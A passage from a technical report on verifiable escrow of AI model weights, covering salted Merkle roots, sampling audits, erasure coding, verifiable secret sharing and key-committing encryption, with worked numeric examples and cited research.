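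Anyone can compute a hash, so anyone who sees the model's hashes can use them to test guesses about the hidden data. Agrawal and colleagues point out that someone who has narrowed the data down to two candidates can hash both and see which one matches. Nobody will guess a megabyte of weights by luck, but someone could get a candidate in other ways. If a criminal stole part of the model, a buyer could use the hashes to confirm that it was genuine before paying. A rival that suspected the developer of building on a public model could hash that model's chunks and look for matches. The root alone would be useful only to someone with the entire file, but each proof also reveals the hash of a neighbouring chunk. The proof for chunk 1,000,000 would therefore let anyone test a guess at chunk 999,999.

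The remedy is a salt, a random number that the depositor adds to each chunk before hashing it. The hash at the bottom of the tree becomes

hᵢ = H(i ‖ sᵢ ‖ xᵢ),

where H is the hash function, xᵢ is chunk number i, sᵢ is its salt and ‖ means joining end to end. With a salt of 32 bytes, even someone who has the right chunk would need to find the right salt among 2²⁵⁶ possibilities to confirm it. The depositor reveals a chunk's salt only when it opens that chunk.

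The closest precedent for states using such commitments is a proposal from arms control. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes that the United States and Russia commit to a record each time they move, repair or dismantle a warhead. Each record is a small salted Merkle tree, so a country can reveal one field, such as the location, and keep the rest secret. The US State Department saw a demonstration of a prototype in 2023, but no treaty uses the scheme.

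Their design also avoids storing the salts, because each country computes them from a single secret key. In an escrow scheme, that key would have to go into the deposit with the weights. Without it, a beneficiary could decrypt the weights but not recompute the root to check them.

### Two files, two roots

The tree described so far covers the plaintext, the readable weights. The depositor should also publish a root for the ciphertext, which the custodians hold and can check in full without a key. The check takes little time. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) estimates that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each with SHA-256, a widely used hash function. At that speed, 2.8 TB takes 17 to 34 minutes, so a custodian could run the check every night. If the check failed, the custodian could use the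 ciphertext's tree to find the damaged chunks and replace them from another custodian's copy. A beneficiary that keeps its own copy of the ciphertext can run the same check without relying on a custodian.

A match shows that nobody has changed the sealed file since the depositor published the root, but encrypted random numbers would also pass every nightly check.

The plaintext root covers the weights themselves, but only someone with the decrypted file can recompute it in full. If the deposit turns out to be faulty when the custodians open it, the two roots help establish who is responsible. If the ciphertext does not match its root, that copy has been damaged or replaced, and another custodian may have a good one. If the ciphertext matches but the decrypted weights do not match the plaintext root, either the key is wrong or the depositor encrypted a different file from the one it committed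 to. The beneficiary would then have good evidence for a legal claim but no working model, so it needs a way to check before release that the two roots correspond to the same weights, such as opening a sample of chunks.

### One canonical file

A hash identifies a file, and one model can exist as many different files. An engineer might save the layers in another order, split the weights among more files or update a date in a header. Any of these changes would alter the root without affecting how the model behaves. Balan and colleagues describe the same problem with digital media, where a hash that links a photograph to a record of its origin no longer matches once someone converts the photograph to another format.

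The agreement therefore has to define one canonical file, down to the last byte. *TAO* (2025), which presents a way to check whether a supplier has run a model correctly, gives a workable method. It sorts the weight grids by name, then hashes each one together with its number format, dimensions and memory layout. The agreement would also need to specify the chunk size, the hash function and the rule for unpaired hashes.

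Number formats need particular care because converting weights to fewer bits rounds them permanently, whereas an engineer can undo a change of order. Kimi K3's compressed public files would have a completely different root from a 2.8 TB version, and the two versions might give slightly different answers. If the developer serves several versions, the agreement has to name the one it covers or require a root for each. A draft by Sharif, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, provides for signing both full-precision and compressed weights.

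A hash of the model's outputs would stay the same if someone reordered the file, but it could change if the model ran on a different type of chip, because different types round numbers differently. *TAO* found that the results of individual operations typically differed by between one part in a million and one in 100,000, which is enough to change the hash. It therefore uses hashes to fix the weights but compares the results using tolerances.

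The commitment must also cover the manifest and every file listed in it. Otherwise the depositor could swap the tokenizer and leave the weights intact. The model-signing format from OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, already covers such bundles with one digital signature on a list of file hashes, including those of the weights, settings and tokenizers. For escrow, the depositor could add the manifest and the smaller files to the same tree as extra chunks, each with its own salt. These files need salts more than the weights do, since a rival could guess a page of settings far more easily than a megabyte of weights.

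### Publishing the root

A depositor that sent the root privately could give different roots to different states, or later deny having sent one. Publishing the root in a public log prevents both, provided nobody can rewrite the log unnoticed. The open-source signing service Sigstore records signatures on AI models in such a log, so a company can notice if a rogue insider releases a model in its name (Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*). These logs are usually Merkle trees too, which lets the operator prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. States would still need to check that they had all received the same log root, in case the operator showed them different versions of the log.

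The technique should soon be part of everyday internet traffic. Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, aims to offer certificates based on Merkle trees in early February 2027 (*Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations*, 2026).

For successive deposits, the parties could borrow another feature from Perry and Zhukov, who include the root of each warhead record in the next one. A depositor would then also have to change every later entry to alter an old one.

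The depositor's signature on the root may be easier to attack than the root itself. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in cryptography that the internet relies on. *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the companies are withholding their methods, and that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, understands that the advance affects at least one widely used public-key system. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from the US government's warning, without official confirmation, that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many digital signatures use, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The American standards agency NIST (2026) remains confident in its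 newer "post-quantum" standards, so a depositor should sign the root with one of those.

A Merkle tree needs only a hash function, and the public signs of weakness so far concern public-key systems. *TensorCommitments* (2026) compares Merkle trees with two newer designs that give much shorter proofs when each node has many branches. With 64 branches per node, a Merkle proof was 63 times larger and took about 17 seconds to check, against 12 milliseconds for the paper's own design. But a tree with two branches per node needs only one neighbouring hash at each level, so its proof is just 704 bytes and shortening it would gain little. The newer designs are also more exposed, because they usually depend on elliptic curves and on a secret from the initial set-up, which anyone who kept it could use to forge proofs. States that distrust each other therefore have good reason to stay with Merkle trees.

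They might still worry about the hash function, especially as the depositor could be a company whose unreleased models find such weaknesses before anyone else hears of them. Perry and Zhukov faced a similar suspicion, because the United States and Russia each fear hidden flaws in the other's standards. They hash everything with an American function and a Russian one and join the results:

H(x) = H_US(x) ‖ H_RU(x).

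When two hash functions are combined, a cheating depositor would have to break both at once to substitute a different file. Proofs remain small, growing from 704 to 1,408 bytes in the 2.8 TB example. The combination strengthens binding but not hiding, because a flaw in either function that leaked information about the weights would leak it here too. A flaw that the depositor discovers only after publishing the root is less dangerous, because the depositor would then have to find a file that matches an existing root, which is harder than preparing two matching files in advance.

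### Noise has a valid root too

Anyone can build a correct Merkle tree over 2.8 terabytes of random numbers, or over a weak model labeled as a strong one, and every chunk will match the root. Binding prevents the depositor from substituting different data later, but it does not show that the original data was the promised model. Research on proofs about AI models often does not address this problem. For example, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes how a customer can check that a particular model produced an answer, but assumes that the commitment to the model's weights is correct.

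Perry and Zhukov's proposal has the same gap, since a country could commit to false warhead records. They answer that both countries already keep accurate databases for their own use. Errors could mean losing track of a warhead, and satellites or spies might expose a second, fake set of records. This argument is much weaker for model weights. A developer can run the real model on its own servers and send a fake one to the custodians with no risk of confusing the two, and satellites can't detect the difference. The root would be much better evidence if the chips serving the public reported the same root.

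A depositor might also use zero-knowledge proofs to prove facts about the committed weights without revealing them. Such a proof has to include the hashing, to show that the hidden weights are the ones behind the root, so the choice of hash function affects how long the proof takes to produce. Proof systems translate a calculation into simple equations called constraints, and *Gotta Hash 'Em All!* (2025) explains that the number of constraints largely determines the proving time. SHA-256 shuffles and combines individual bits, which is very fast on ordinary chips but takes a great many constraints. Poseidon, a hash function designed for proofs, needs fewer because it uses only additions and multiplications of large numbers. *ZKPU* (2026) calls it the "de facto choice", although building Merkle trees still takes most of the time needed to produce a proof.

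Perry and Zhukov cite a comparison in which proving that one item belongs to a large Merkle tree takes about 826,000 constraints with SHA-256 and 4,050 with Poseidon, a 200-fold difference. The SHA-256 figure covers 30 levels, so hashing each 64-byte pair takes about 27,500 constraints. The 2.8 TB file contains almost 44 billion 64-byte blocks, so hashing all of them inside a proof would take about 1.2 quadrillion constraints with SHA-256, and roughly six trillion with Poseidon if the same ratio held.

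Poseidon is slower than SHA-256 on ordinary processors, and cryptographers have had fewer years to look for flaws in it. A depositor could publish one root of each kind, SHA-256 for routine checks and Poseidon for proofs, but could then compute the first from the real model and the second from a fake. Proving that both came from the same file would mean running SHA-256 inside a proof, which is the heavy computation that Poseidon was meant to avoid. A partial check that needs less computation is to test every chunk that the depositor opens against both roots.

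## How much can be learned by opening a random sample?

A deposit has two published roots, one for the readable weights and one for the encrypted file. A dishonest depositor could compute the first from the model that passed the restore test and the second from a file of noise. To catch this, auditors can have the depositor open a few hundred randomly chosen chunks and check each one against both roots. No developer appears to have used such an audit on a deposit of weights. The design below adapts methods that cryptographers developed for checking files held by storage companies.

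### One audit, step by step

The depositor publishes both roots, and the two sides agree on the number of samples, before anyone knows which chunks the auditors will ask for. The audit then has four steps:

1. The depositor and the beneficiary each pick a secret random number and publish its hash. Once both hashes are out, each side reveals its number, and anyone can hash the two together to get a seed, R.
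2. The seed determines the chunks. With 2.8 million chunks, sample number j is chunk H(R ‖ j) mod 2,800,000, where "mod" means the remainder after division.
3. For each of these chunks, the depositor reveals the salt, the Merkle proofs and a key that opens only that chunk.
4. The auditors take the encrypted chunk from a custodian's copy and check it against the ciphertext root. They then decrypt it and check the result against the plaintext root.

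The samples should be chosen with a joint seed that combines a random number from each side, because a depositor choosing alone would avoid the bad chunks and a beneficiary choosing alone could ask for every chunk of a layer it wanted to copy. The choice is unpredictable as long as at least one side picks its number at random. The side that reveals its number second learns the seed first and might refuse to continue if it dislikes the result, so the agreement should treat a refusal by the depositor as a failed audit and a refusal by the beneficiary as forfeiting the audit. A chunk that the depositor cannot open should count as bad, since the depositor could otherwise hide a bad chunk by claiming to have lost its key.

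Each chunk needs its own key because a single key for the whole file would expose everything at the first audit. The depositor can derive the chunk keys from one master key K:

kᵢ = H(K ‖ i).

Someone who learns k₅ cannot derive K or k₆ from it. The depositor also can't invent a key that decrypts a chunk of noise into the right weights. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys but 2⁸'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible one-megabyte chunks, so such a key almost certainly does not exist. But the depositor supplies these keys during the audit, so a successful audit doesn't show that the custodians' pieces would rebuild the same K.

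### How many samples are enough

Suppose that a fraction f of the chunks is bad. One random sample misses all the bad chunks with probability 1 − f, and k independent samples miss them with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

For a 99% chance of drawing at least one bad sample, the number of samples k must be at least ln 0.01 / ln(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the file that is bad. This is roughly 4.6/f when f is small. A file of pure noise fails on the first sample, and 7 samples are enough if half the file is missing because a transfer broke off. It takes 44 samples if 10% is bad, 459 if 1% is bad, and about 4,600 if 0.1% is bad.

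The formula does not depend on the file's size, so 459 samples work as well on 2.8 terabytes as on 2.8 gigabytes. For the 2.8 TB file, they total 459 MB, or 0.016% of the weights. A pass means that a deposit with 1% of its chunks bad would have had only a 1% chance of passing, not that this deposit is 99% likely to be sound.

Research on storing files with untrusted companies uses the same arithmetic. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) introduced a protocol in which the company proves that it still has a customer's file by answering challenges about random blocks. Their longer account, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives an example in which 100 of a file's 10,000 blocks are damaged and checking 460 blocks at random reveals the damage more than 99% of the time.

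Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, wanted a stronger guarantee, that the customer could get the entire file back. In their scheme, the customer encrypts the file and hides random check values, called sentinels, among its blocks. The company can't tell sentinels from data, so if it damages part of the file, it will probably damage some sentinels too. In their example, a 2 GB file has a million sentinels and the customer checks 1,000 a day, so they last almost three years. If 0.5% of the file is damaged, one day's check has at least a 71% chance of detecting it, and the chance that twelve daily checks all miss it is less than one in a million.

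Both designs assume that the customer prepared the file honestly and that only the storage company might cheat. In escrow, the depositor prepares the file and is also the main suspect. This difference matters most when the damage is small.

### One bad chunk in 2.8 million

If only one chunk is bad, auditors who open 459 random chunks will find it about 0.016% of the time, or once in 6,100 audits. To have an even chance of finding it, they would have to open half the file.

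Damaging one chunk can be enough to ruin a model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that the model Llama-7B could produce only gibberish after they set one of its weights to zero. Its average score on a set of standard tests fell from 70% to 35%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights instead lowered the average by less than one point. They found at most six of these "super weights" in any model they examined, and could locate them by running the model once on a single prompt. A depositor could easily find the super weights in its own model the same way.

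Later work confirms the effect but suggests that it varies between models. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment on five models at the positions that Yu and colleagues had listed, and all five collapsed. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights they could find in the relevant layers, with no measurable effect. This shows that size alone does not identify a super weight. Those five models may still have super weights, because Subramanian and colleagues didn't search them with the original method.

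The evidence is also mixed for models built from many experts, such as Kimi K3. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, tested several of them and found that all but Qwen3-MoE still wrote coherent text after losing their candidate super weights. Qwen3-MoE broke down when Wesel zeroed three weights. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removed whole experts instead. Without 10 of its 15,677 experts, DeepSeek-R1's average score on five difficult tests fell from 75.6 to 1.8, while removing experts at random made almost no difference. If those ten experts took up a proportionate share of the file, about 0.06%, an audit of 459 chunks would find the damage only a quarter of the time, and an audit of 4,600 chunks would find it about 95% of the time.

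Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, looked for the weights whose removal does the most damage by combining each weight's size with its effect on the model's errors. Removing about 1,500 weights from a model with three billion parameters (0.5 per million) brought its scores close to zero on most of their tests. Nobody has shown that removing one weight could ruin a model the size of Kimi K3, but a depositor can experiment on its own model for as long as it likes. A beneficiary should therefore assume that a handful of bad chunks would be enough to ruin the model.

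A single altered weight would be the easiest damage to undo. If the deposit includes the hashes of all the chunks, a beneficiary that decrypts the file after release can see which chunk is wrong. If each chunk holds a million one-byte weights, the beneficiary could try each of the 255 other values in each position until the hash matched. That means hashing about 255 terabytes, which would take an ordinary processor one to two days at the speed given earlier for SHA-256. A competent cheat would therefore replace the whole chunk with noise, because the beneficiary could not guess a million weights and the chance of detection would be the same.

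### Spare chunks for repairs

Sampling misses small damage, so the beneficiary needs a way to repair it. An erasure code adds spare chunks that the beneficiary can use to rebuild missing ones. The classic version, the Reed–Solomon code, uses the same kind of curve as Shamir's method for splitting keys. At each byte position, the bytes from 223 chunks define one such curve, and the depositor can compute 32 more points on it, one for each of 32 spare chunks. Any 223 of the resulting 255 chunks are enough to rebuild the rest. The hashes show which chunks are bad, so the code only has to rebuild chunks in known places.

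The depositor has to apply the code before encrypting the file. A code applied afterwards would protect against a disk failure at the custodian, but if the depositor had encrypted noise in place of a chunk, the code would only restore the noise.

Coding and random sampling work better together than alone. The survey *Scaling Blockchains with Error Correction Codes* (2022) notes that random sampling of uncoded data fails for blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, because someone can hide a piece too small for the samples to find. With a code, a cheat has to spoil enough chunks to defeat the repair, and sampling is good at finding that much damage.

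How hard it is to cheat depends on how the depositor arranges the code. For speed, practical systems usually divide a file into small groups and code each group separately, as in the example of 223 chunks plus 32. Anyone who knows the groups can destroy data by spoiling only 33 chunks in one of them. Juels and Kaliski prevent this by having the customer shuffle the encrypted blocks in a secret order, so that the storage company cannot tell which blocks belong together. Ateniese and colleagues also rely on hiding the groups. This defence fails in escrow because the depositor, who is the potential cheat, does the shuffling and so knows the groups.

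Arranging the chunks in a grid works better. The depositor puts the 2.8 million chunks in a square of 1,674 rows and 1,674 columns, then adds 167 check chunks to every row and column, which makes the square 1,841 by 1,841 and the file 21% larger. The beneficiary can repair any row or column with up to 167 bad chunks, and each repair may make another one possible. Repair fails only if every row and column that still has a bad chunk has at least 168 of them, which requires at least 168 × 168 = 28,224 bad chunks. Even a depositor who knows the layout must corrupt at least that many to prevent a full repair.

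| Arrangement | Extra storage | Fewest bad chunks that destroy data | Chance that 459 samples find one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No code | None | 1 of 2.8 million | 0.016% |
| Groups of 223 plus 32, known to the cheat | 14% | 33 of 3.2 million | 0.5% |
| Grid with 167 check chunks per row and column | 21% | 28,224 of 3.4 million | 98% |
| One code over the whole file, doubling its size | 100% | Just over half of 5.6 million | Practically 100% |

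With the grid, about 550 samples give a 99% chance of at least one hit, and the chance that 2,000 samples all miss is less than one in ten million. A single code over the whole file would be stronger still, but computing it over millions of chunks is much more demanding.

These figures assume that the check chunks are correct. A dishonest depositor could fill them with random numbers and include those numbers in the plaintext root, so every sample would match the root. If it then spoiled one important chunk, the repair would fail. *Coded Merkle Tree* (2019) calls the blockchain version an "incorrect-coding attack". Computers with little storage sample a new block of transactions to confirm that its producer has published all of it. A producer that uses false check data can pass this sampling while hiding a single piece, which nobody can then reconstruct.

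Blockchain designers mostly rely on other participants to detect coding errors. In *LazyLedger* (2019), computers that have the full block recompute the code and send the others proof of any error. This would not work for escrow, because no outsider can read all the chunks before release. *Information Dispersal with Provable Retrievability for Rollups* (2021) describes an alternative in which the producer commits to the curve itself, so false points cannot pass verification. The common versions depend on elliptic curves, which may no longer be safe. It would be simpler for the restore testers to do the coding. They already have the readable weights, the formula is public, and they could compute the check chunks and the root of the enlarged file before anyone encrypts it.

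### What a matching chunk proves

An auditor who decrypts a chunk sees a megabyte of numbers. Trained weights tend to cluster around zero, so the auditor could probably tell them from uniformly random bytes. But a depositor could generate random numbers with the same spread, or take the chunk from a weaker model with the same architecture. The auditor would have little chance of noticing either trick from a single megabyte. A zero in place of a super weight wouldn't stand out among a million other weights either.

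A match therefore shows only that the depositor encrypted the chunk it had committed to. If the depositor simply announced the plaintext root, even an audit of the entire file would not reveal that it had zeroed a super weight before computing the root. But if independent testers ran the model, measured its performance and hashed the weights themselves to produce the root, each matching chunk connects the sealed file to the model they tested.

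### What the audits give away

An audit of 459 chunks reveals 459 MB of weights, and repeated audits add up. A beneficiary that ran one audit a month for ten years would see about 2% of the file. With daily audits over the same period, it would see about 45%, allowing for chunks drawn more than once. If eight beneficiaries each ran monthly audits for ten years and pooled the results, they would have about 15%.

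*Foundations of Data Availability Sampling*, by Hall-Andersen, Simkin and Wagner, describes how a blockchain network can confirm that data is fully available without any participant downloading all of it. Many participants each take a few samples. Together the samples may contain the whole block, which is harmless because the block is meant to be public. But if beneficiaries sampled a sealed model this way and their samples together contained all of it, they would have copied the model.

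A random two per cent of a model will not run, but it could still reveal the number format or help a rival show that the developer had built on a public model. If the tree covers the whole manifest, the sample might also include a page of the developer's system prompt, which is more sensitive than a megabyte of weights. The parties could exclude the small files from the draw and check them in full during the restore test.

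Showing the auditors less of each sample would also help protect the weights. A closed machine could decrypt the chunks, compare them with the root and display only "match" or "no match". But the beneficiary would have to trust the machine, and a rigged one might always display "match". Testing it with a few deliberately damaged chunks would not prove it honest, because the ciphertext root is public, so a rigged machine could detect an altered chunk and display "no match" without decrypting anything. If auditors instead examined decrypted chunks in a sealed room and carried nothing out, they would similarly have to trust the room's computers.

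A cap on the number of samples over the life of a deposit is the better remedy, because one good audit makes most later ones unnecessary. In Juels and Kaliski's scheme, the customer checks every day because the company might lose data at any time. With a sealed deposit, the custodians can hash the whole ciphertext every night. If it still matches its root, a chunk that opened correctly in the first audit will open correctly with the same key years later. Later audits therefore only add new samples, and the parties might as well take all the samples at the start, when the depositor can still repair a fault.

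With the grid, the parties could cap the total number of opened chunks at 2,000 and open them all in one audit. That would reveal 2 GB, or about 0.06% of the enlarged file. The depositor could open the chunks in front of all the beneficiaries at once, and anyone could repeat the calculations without trusting a machine. A new deposit would need a new audit. If the new model is a light revision of the old one, most of its weights will be almost the same, and samples from successive versions would gradually add up to an approximate copy. The cap should therefore cover the whole family of models rather than reset with each release.

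## Can the encryption itself prove that the right keys open the right weights?

A sampling audit can succeed even if the custodians' shares would not rebuild the right master key, K. The beneficiary therefore needs proof that the shares would rebuild K and that K decrypts the sealed file into the committed weights.

The proof about the file takes far more computation than the proof about the shares. To encrypt a large file, the depositor would use a symmetric cipher, such as the standard AES, which locks and unlocks with the same key and can process gigabytes per second. The depositor then splits only the key among the custodians, so the proof about the shares has to cover just 32 bytes instead of the file's 2.8 terabytes.

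### Shares that anyone can check

With Shamir's basic method, a holder can't tell whether its share lies on the same curve as everyone else's. Feldman offered a remedy in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* (1987). The depositor publishes powers of a fixed number, using the secret numbers as exponents. Computing a power is quick, but recovering the exponent, known as the discrete logarithm problem, is supposed to be infeasible when the numbers are large enough.

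Suppose any two of three holders should be able to rebuild the secret. To keep the numbers small, we replace every power below with its remainder after division by 23. Powers of 2 and 3 then repeat every 11 steps, so we can replace each exponent with its remainder after division by 11.

The depositor picks the secret line f(x) = 4 + 3x, which gives the shares f(1) = 7, f(2) = 10 and f(3) = 2. It publishes 2⁴ = 16 and 2³ = 8. Anyone can compute 16 × 8ⁱ, which equals 2 to the power of holder i's share, without learning the share. For holder 2, 16 × 8 × 8 = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 12. Holder 2 raises 2 to its own share of 10 and also gets 12, so its share is on the line. A false share of 9 would give 6.

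In this version each holder can check only its own share, and a beneficiary would have to trust the custodians about the rest. Publicly verifiable secret sharing lets anyone check every share. In *A Simple Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing Scheme* (Schoenmakers, 1999), each holder has a private key x and a public key, here 3ˣ, which others use to encrypt messages to it. The depositor raises each holder's public key to the power of that holder's share and publishes the result as the encrypted share.

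| Holder | Private key | Public key | Share | Check value anyone can compute | Encrypted share | Opened share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 13 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

For holder 2, the depositor must show that the same exponent turns 2 into the check value 12 and the public key 13 into the encrypted share 16. It does so without revealing that the exponent is 10:

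1. It picks a random number, say 6, and publishes 2⁶ = 18 and 13⁶ = 6.
2. It receives a challenge, say 3. In practice the challenge is a hash of the published values, so the depositor can't choose it.
3. It answers with 6 − 3 × 10 = −24, which is 9 after adding 33.
4. Anyone can check that 2⁹ × 12³ = 18 and 13⁹ × 16³ = 6.

The random number hides the share. If the two exponents differed, the depositor could answer only one of the 11 possible challenges. With realistically large numbers, its chance of success would be negligible.

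To rebuild the secret, holders 1 and 2 use their private keys to open their shares, which gives 2 and 8. On a straight line f(0) = 2f(1) − f(2), so they compute 2² ÷ 8. Modulo 23, dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 3, because 8 × 3 = 24 leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 4 × 3 = 12, which equals 3⁴ modulo 23, the value the depositor shared. The hash of this value can serve as K.

For a key that any six of nine states can rebuild, the depositor publishes 25 numbers: six for the curve, nine encrypted shares, nine answers and one challenge. They total 800 bytes, at 32 bytes each, and an ordinary computer can check them in a fraction of a second. Each holder also proves that it decrypted its share correctly, so the others can detect a state that contributes a false number to spoil the key and call on another holder instead. A state could still wait for five honest shares and then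 withhold its own.

Opening a share does not expose the custodian's private key, so custodians can use the same keys many times in Schoenmakers's scheme. They could therefore rehearse recovery every year. The depositor would share a meaningless test value, and the custodians would rebuild it to show that they still have their private keys, without reconstructing K.

The method has been settled for decades, but the mathematical problem behind it may not remain hard to solve. *Verifiable Secret Sharing Simplified* presents a newer family of publicly checkable protocols that still relies on discrete logarithms. If Valsorda is right that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken, an attacker could compute the secret exponent from the published curve values and derive K. An attacker who also had a copy of the ciphertext could then decrypt the model without any custodian's help.

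One solution is to deliver the shares privately, perhaps by diplomatic courier. Schoenmakers notes that schemes that hide the secret from unlimited computing power need a private channel to each holder. Someone who breaks the elliptic-curve cryptography ten years later then learns nothing, but a depositor who can break it when the shares are handed out could hand out false ones. The other solution is to replace the vulnerable encryption.

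### Encrypting a key so that outsiders can check it

Verifiable encryption covers more kinds of secret and more kinds of encryption. The depositor encrypts a secret under a custodian's public key and proves to a third party that the secret has a stated property. If the proof passes, the custodian is guaranteed to recover a secret with that property, even if the depositor cheats. The third party learns nothing else about the secret.

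An early construction by Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, from 1998, works by coin tosses. The depositor has a secret exponent s, and everyone knows the power d = gˢ. The two sides repeat the following steps 40 times:

1. The depositor picks a random number s′ and encrypts it under the custodian's public key. It sends the beneficiary a hash of the ciphertext together with g to the power s′.
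2. The beneficiary tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the depositor reveals s′ and the random numbers used in the encryption. The beneficiary repeats the calculation and compares the hash.
4. On tails, the depositor reveals the ciphertext and the sum s″ = s′ + s. The beneficiary divides g to the power s″ by d, which should give g to the power s′, and compares the hash.

The sum reveals nothing about s, because s′ is random. But a custodian who decrypts s′ from any tails round that the depositor prepared honestly can subtract it from s″ to get s. A depositor who encrypted junk can prepare each round for heads or for tails but not both, so it has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing 40 rounds. The exchange takes about 4 kilobytes. If no live opponent tosses the coins, a cheating depositor could retry in private until it passed, so Asokan and colleagues recommend about 80 rounds in that case.

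*Practical Verifiable Encryption and Decryption of Discrete Logarithms* (Camenisch and Shoup, 2003) replaces the coin tosses with a single three-message proof. This method produces one short ciphertext, whereas the older one requires the beneficiary to keep the record of the exchange. It also lets a custodian prove that it decrypted correctly. Both methods attach to the ciphertext a label that nobody can later change, and Camenisch and Shoup suggest using it to record the conditions for decryption. The label could hold an escrow agreement's release terms, though the custodians would still have to judge whether those terms had been met.

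Neither scheme directly handles an AES key, and Camenisch and Shoup's encryption fails if someone can factor the large number in the public key. *Verifiable Encryption from MPC-in-the-Head* (Takahashi and Zaverucha, 2024) overcomes both limits. The problem that motivated it is almost the same as escrow. A secure device exports an encrypted backup of its keys for another device, and the administrator can't tell whether the backup will work without importing it, which would spread the keys further than necessary.

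Their method starts from a calculation that several people could do together without any of them knowing the key. In the simplest version, the depositor splits K into three random shares that combine to give K. It then simulates three people who use the shares to encrypt a known block of text with AES, and encrypts each person's share under the custodian's public key. The beneficiary chooses two of the three people, and the depositor reveals those two people's records. The beneficiary checks that both followed the rules and that the calculation gave the right result. The beneficiary learns nothing about K from two shares, but the custodian can decrypt the third and combine all three to recover K.

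A cheat might escape one such check, so the depositor repeats it. In the most compact version that Takahashi and Zaverucha tested, the depositor simulates 256 people and does this 16 times, which reduces a cheat's chance of escaping to roughly one in 256¹⁶, or 2¹²⁸. The custodian's encryption scheme was Kyber, the basis of a NIST post-quantum standard. The proof was 22 kilobytes and took 67 milliseconds to make and about as long to check.

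Takahashi and Zaverucha found that an older general method for verifiable encryption is insecure when used with encryption schemes that on rare occasions decrypt incorrectly, as many post-quantum schemes do. A dishonest depositor could get the beneficiary to accept a ciphertext that decrypts to random data. A standard modification, which Kyber already includes, prevents this.

### One ciphertext, one key

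A proof about K gives little assurance if a different key also opens the file. AES-GCM, the most common way of using AES on files, allows this. Its tag exposes tampering but does not tie the ciphertext to a single key. *How to Abuse and Fix Authenticated Encryption Without Key Commitment* (Albertini, Duong and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that produces AES-GCM ciphertexts which open to two different valid files, such as PDFs or medical images. *Efficient Committing Authenticated Encryption* lists other popular schemes with the same weakness, including ChaCha20/Poly1305. In escrow, a chunk could open to real weights under the key shown to auditors and to junk under the key held by the custodians, with a valid tag both times.

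The remedy is key commitment, which stores a value computed from the key alongside the ciphertext. Whoever opens the file recomputes the value and rejects the key if the two don't match. *Blockcipher-Based Key Commitment for Nonce-Derived Schemes* (Kampanakis, Halevi and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a value for XAES, Valsorda's scheme based on AES-GCM. Computing it takes three extra AES operations per message, compared with 62,500 to encrypt a 1 MB chunk. Each value is 32 bytes, which adds up to about 90 MB for 2.8 million chunks. The depositor would have to split the file anyway, because AES-GCM limits a single message to about 69 GB.

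The check value must be long enough to prevent cheating. The US government's Clipper chip sent an escrowed copy of the key with each encrypted phone call and protected that copy with a 16-bit checksum. Matt Blaze showed in 1994 that this was too short to stop users from substituting a fake. Even one 128-bit AES block is too short to tie the proof to a single key, because someone with enough computing power could find two keys that give the same result in about 2⁶⁴ attempts. Takahashi and Zaverucha therefore recommend proving that the key encrypts two known blocks correctly, which at most doubles the size and time of their proof.

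### Encrypting 2.8 terabytes inside a proof

The depositor could show most directly that K opens the right weights by proving in zero knowledge that decrypting every byte of the sealed file with K gives data that hashes to the plaintext root. *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) uses this kind of proof to sell single documents, most of which are millions of times smaller than a model. The seller encrypts a document with a symmetric cipher, proves that it did so correctly, and releases the key in exchange for payment.

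Nobody appears to have published a speed for proving AES encryption in bulk, so any estimate for 2.8 TB has to be extrapolated from other measurements. *Benchmarks Report* (2026) compares 15 proof systems on an Apple M1 computer. The fastest at SHA-256, Binius, took 103 milliseconds to prove the hash of 2,048 bytes. Only two of the 15 systems hide the data, resist quantum computers and offer full 128-bit security, and Binius is not one of them. Ligetron, which is, was about 50 times slower than Binius.

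Computer Architecture Today, a blog for computer hardware researchers, gives a rougher estimate that producing a proof takes 100,000 to a million times as long as the original calculation. *Fair Data Exchange at Near-Plaintext Efficiency* (Khabbazian, 2025) reports that an earlier scheme for selling files would have needed about 11 hours to prove the encryption of 128 MiB.

| Basis of the estimate | Time for 2.8 TB on one machine |
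| --- | --- |
| AES at Takahashi and Zaverucha's fastest setting, 12.4 ms per 16-byte block | 69 years |
| SHA-256 with Binius | 4.5 years |
| SHA-256 with Ligetron | About 220 years |
| AES at 2 GB per second, multiplied by 100,000 to a million | 4 to 44 years |
| The earlier file-selling scheme that Khabbazian describes | 26 years |

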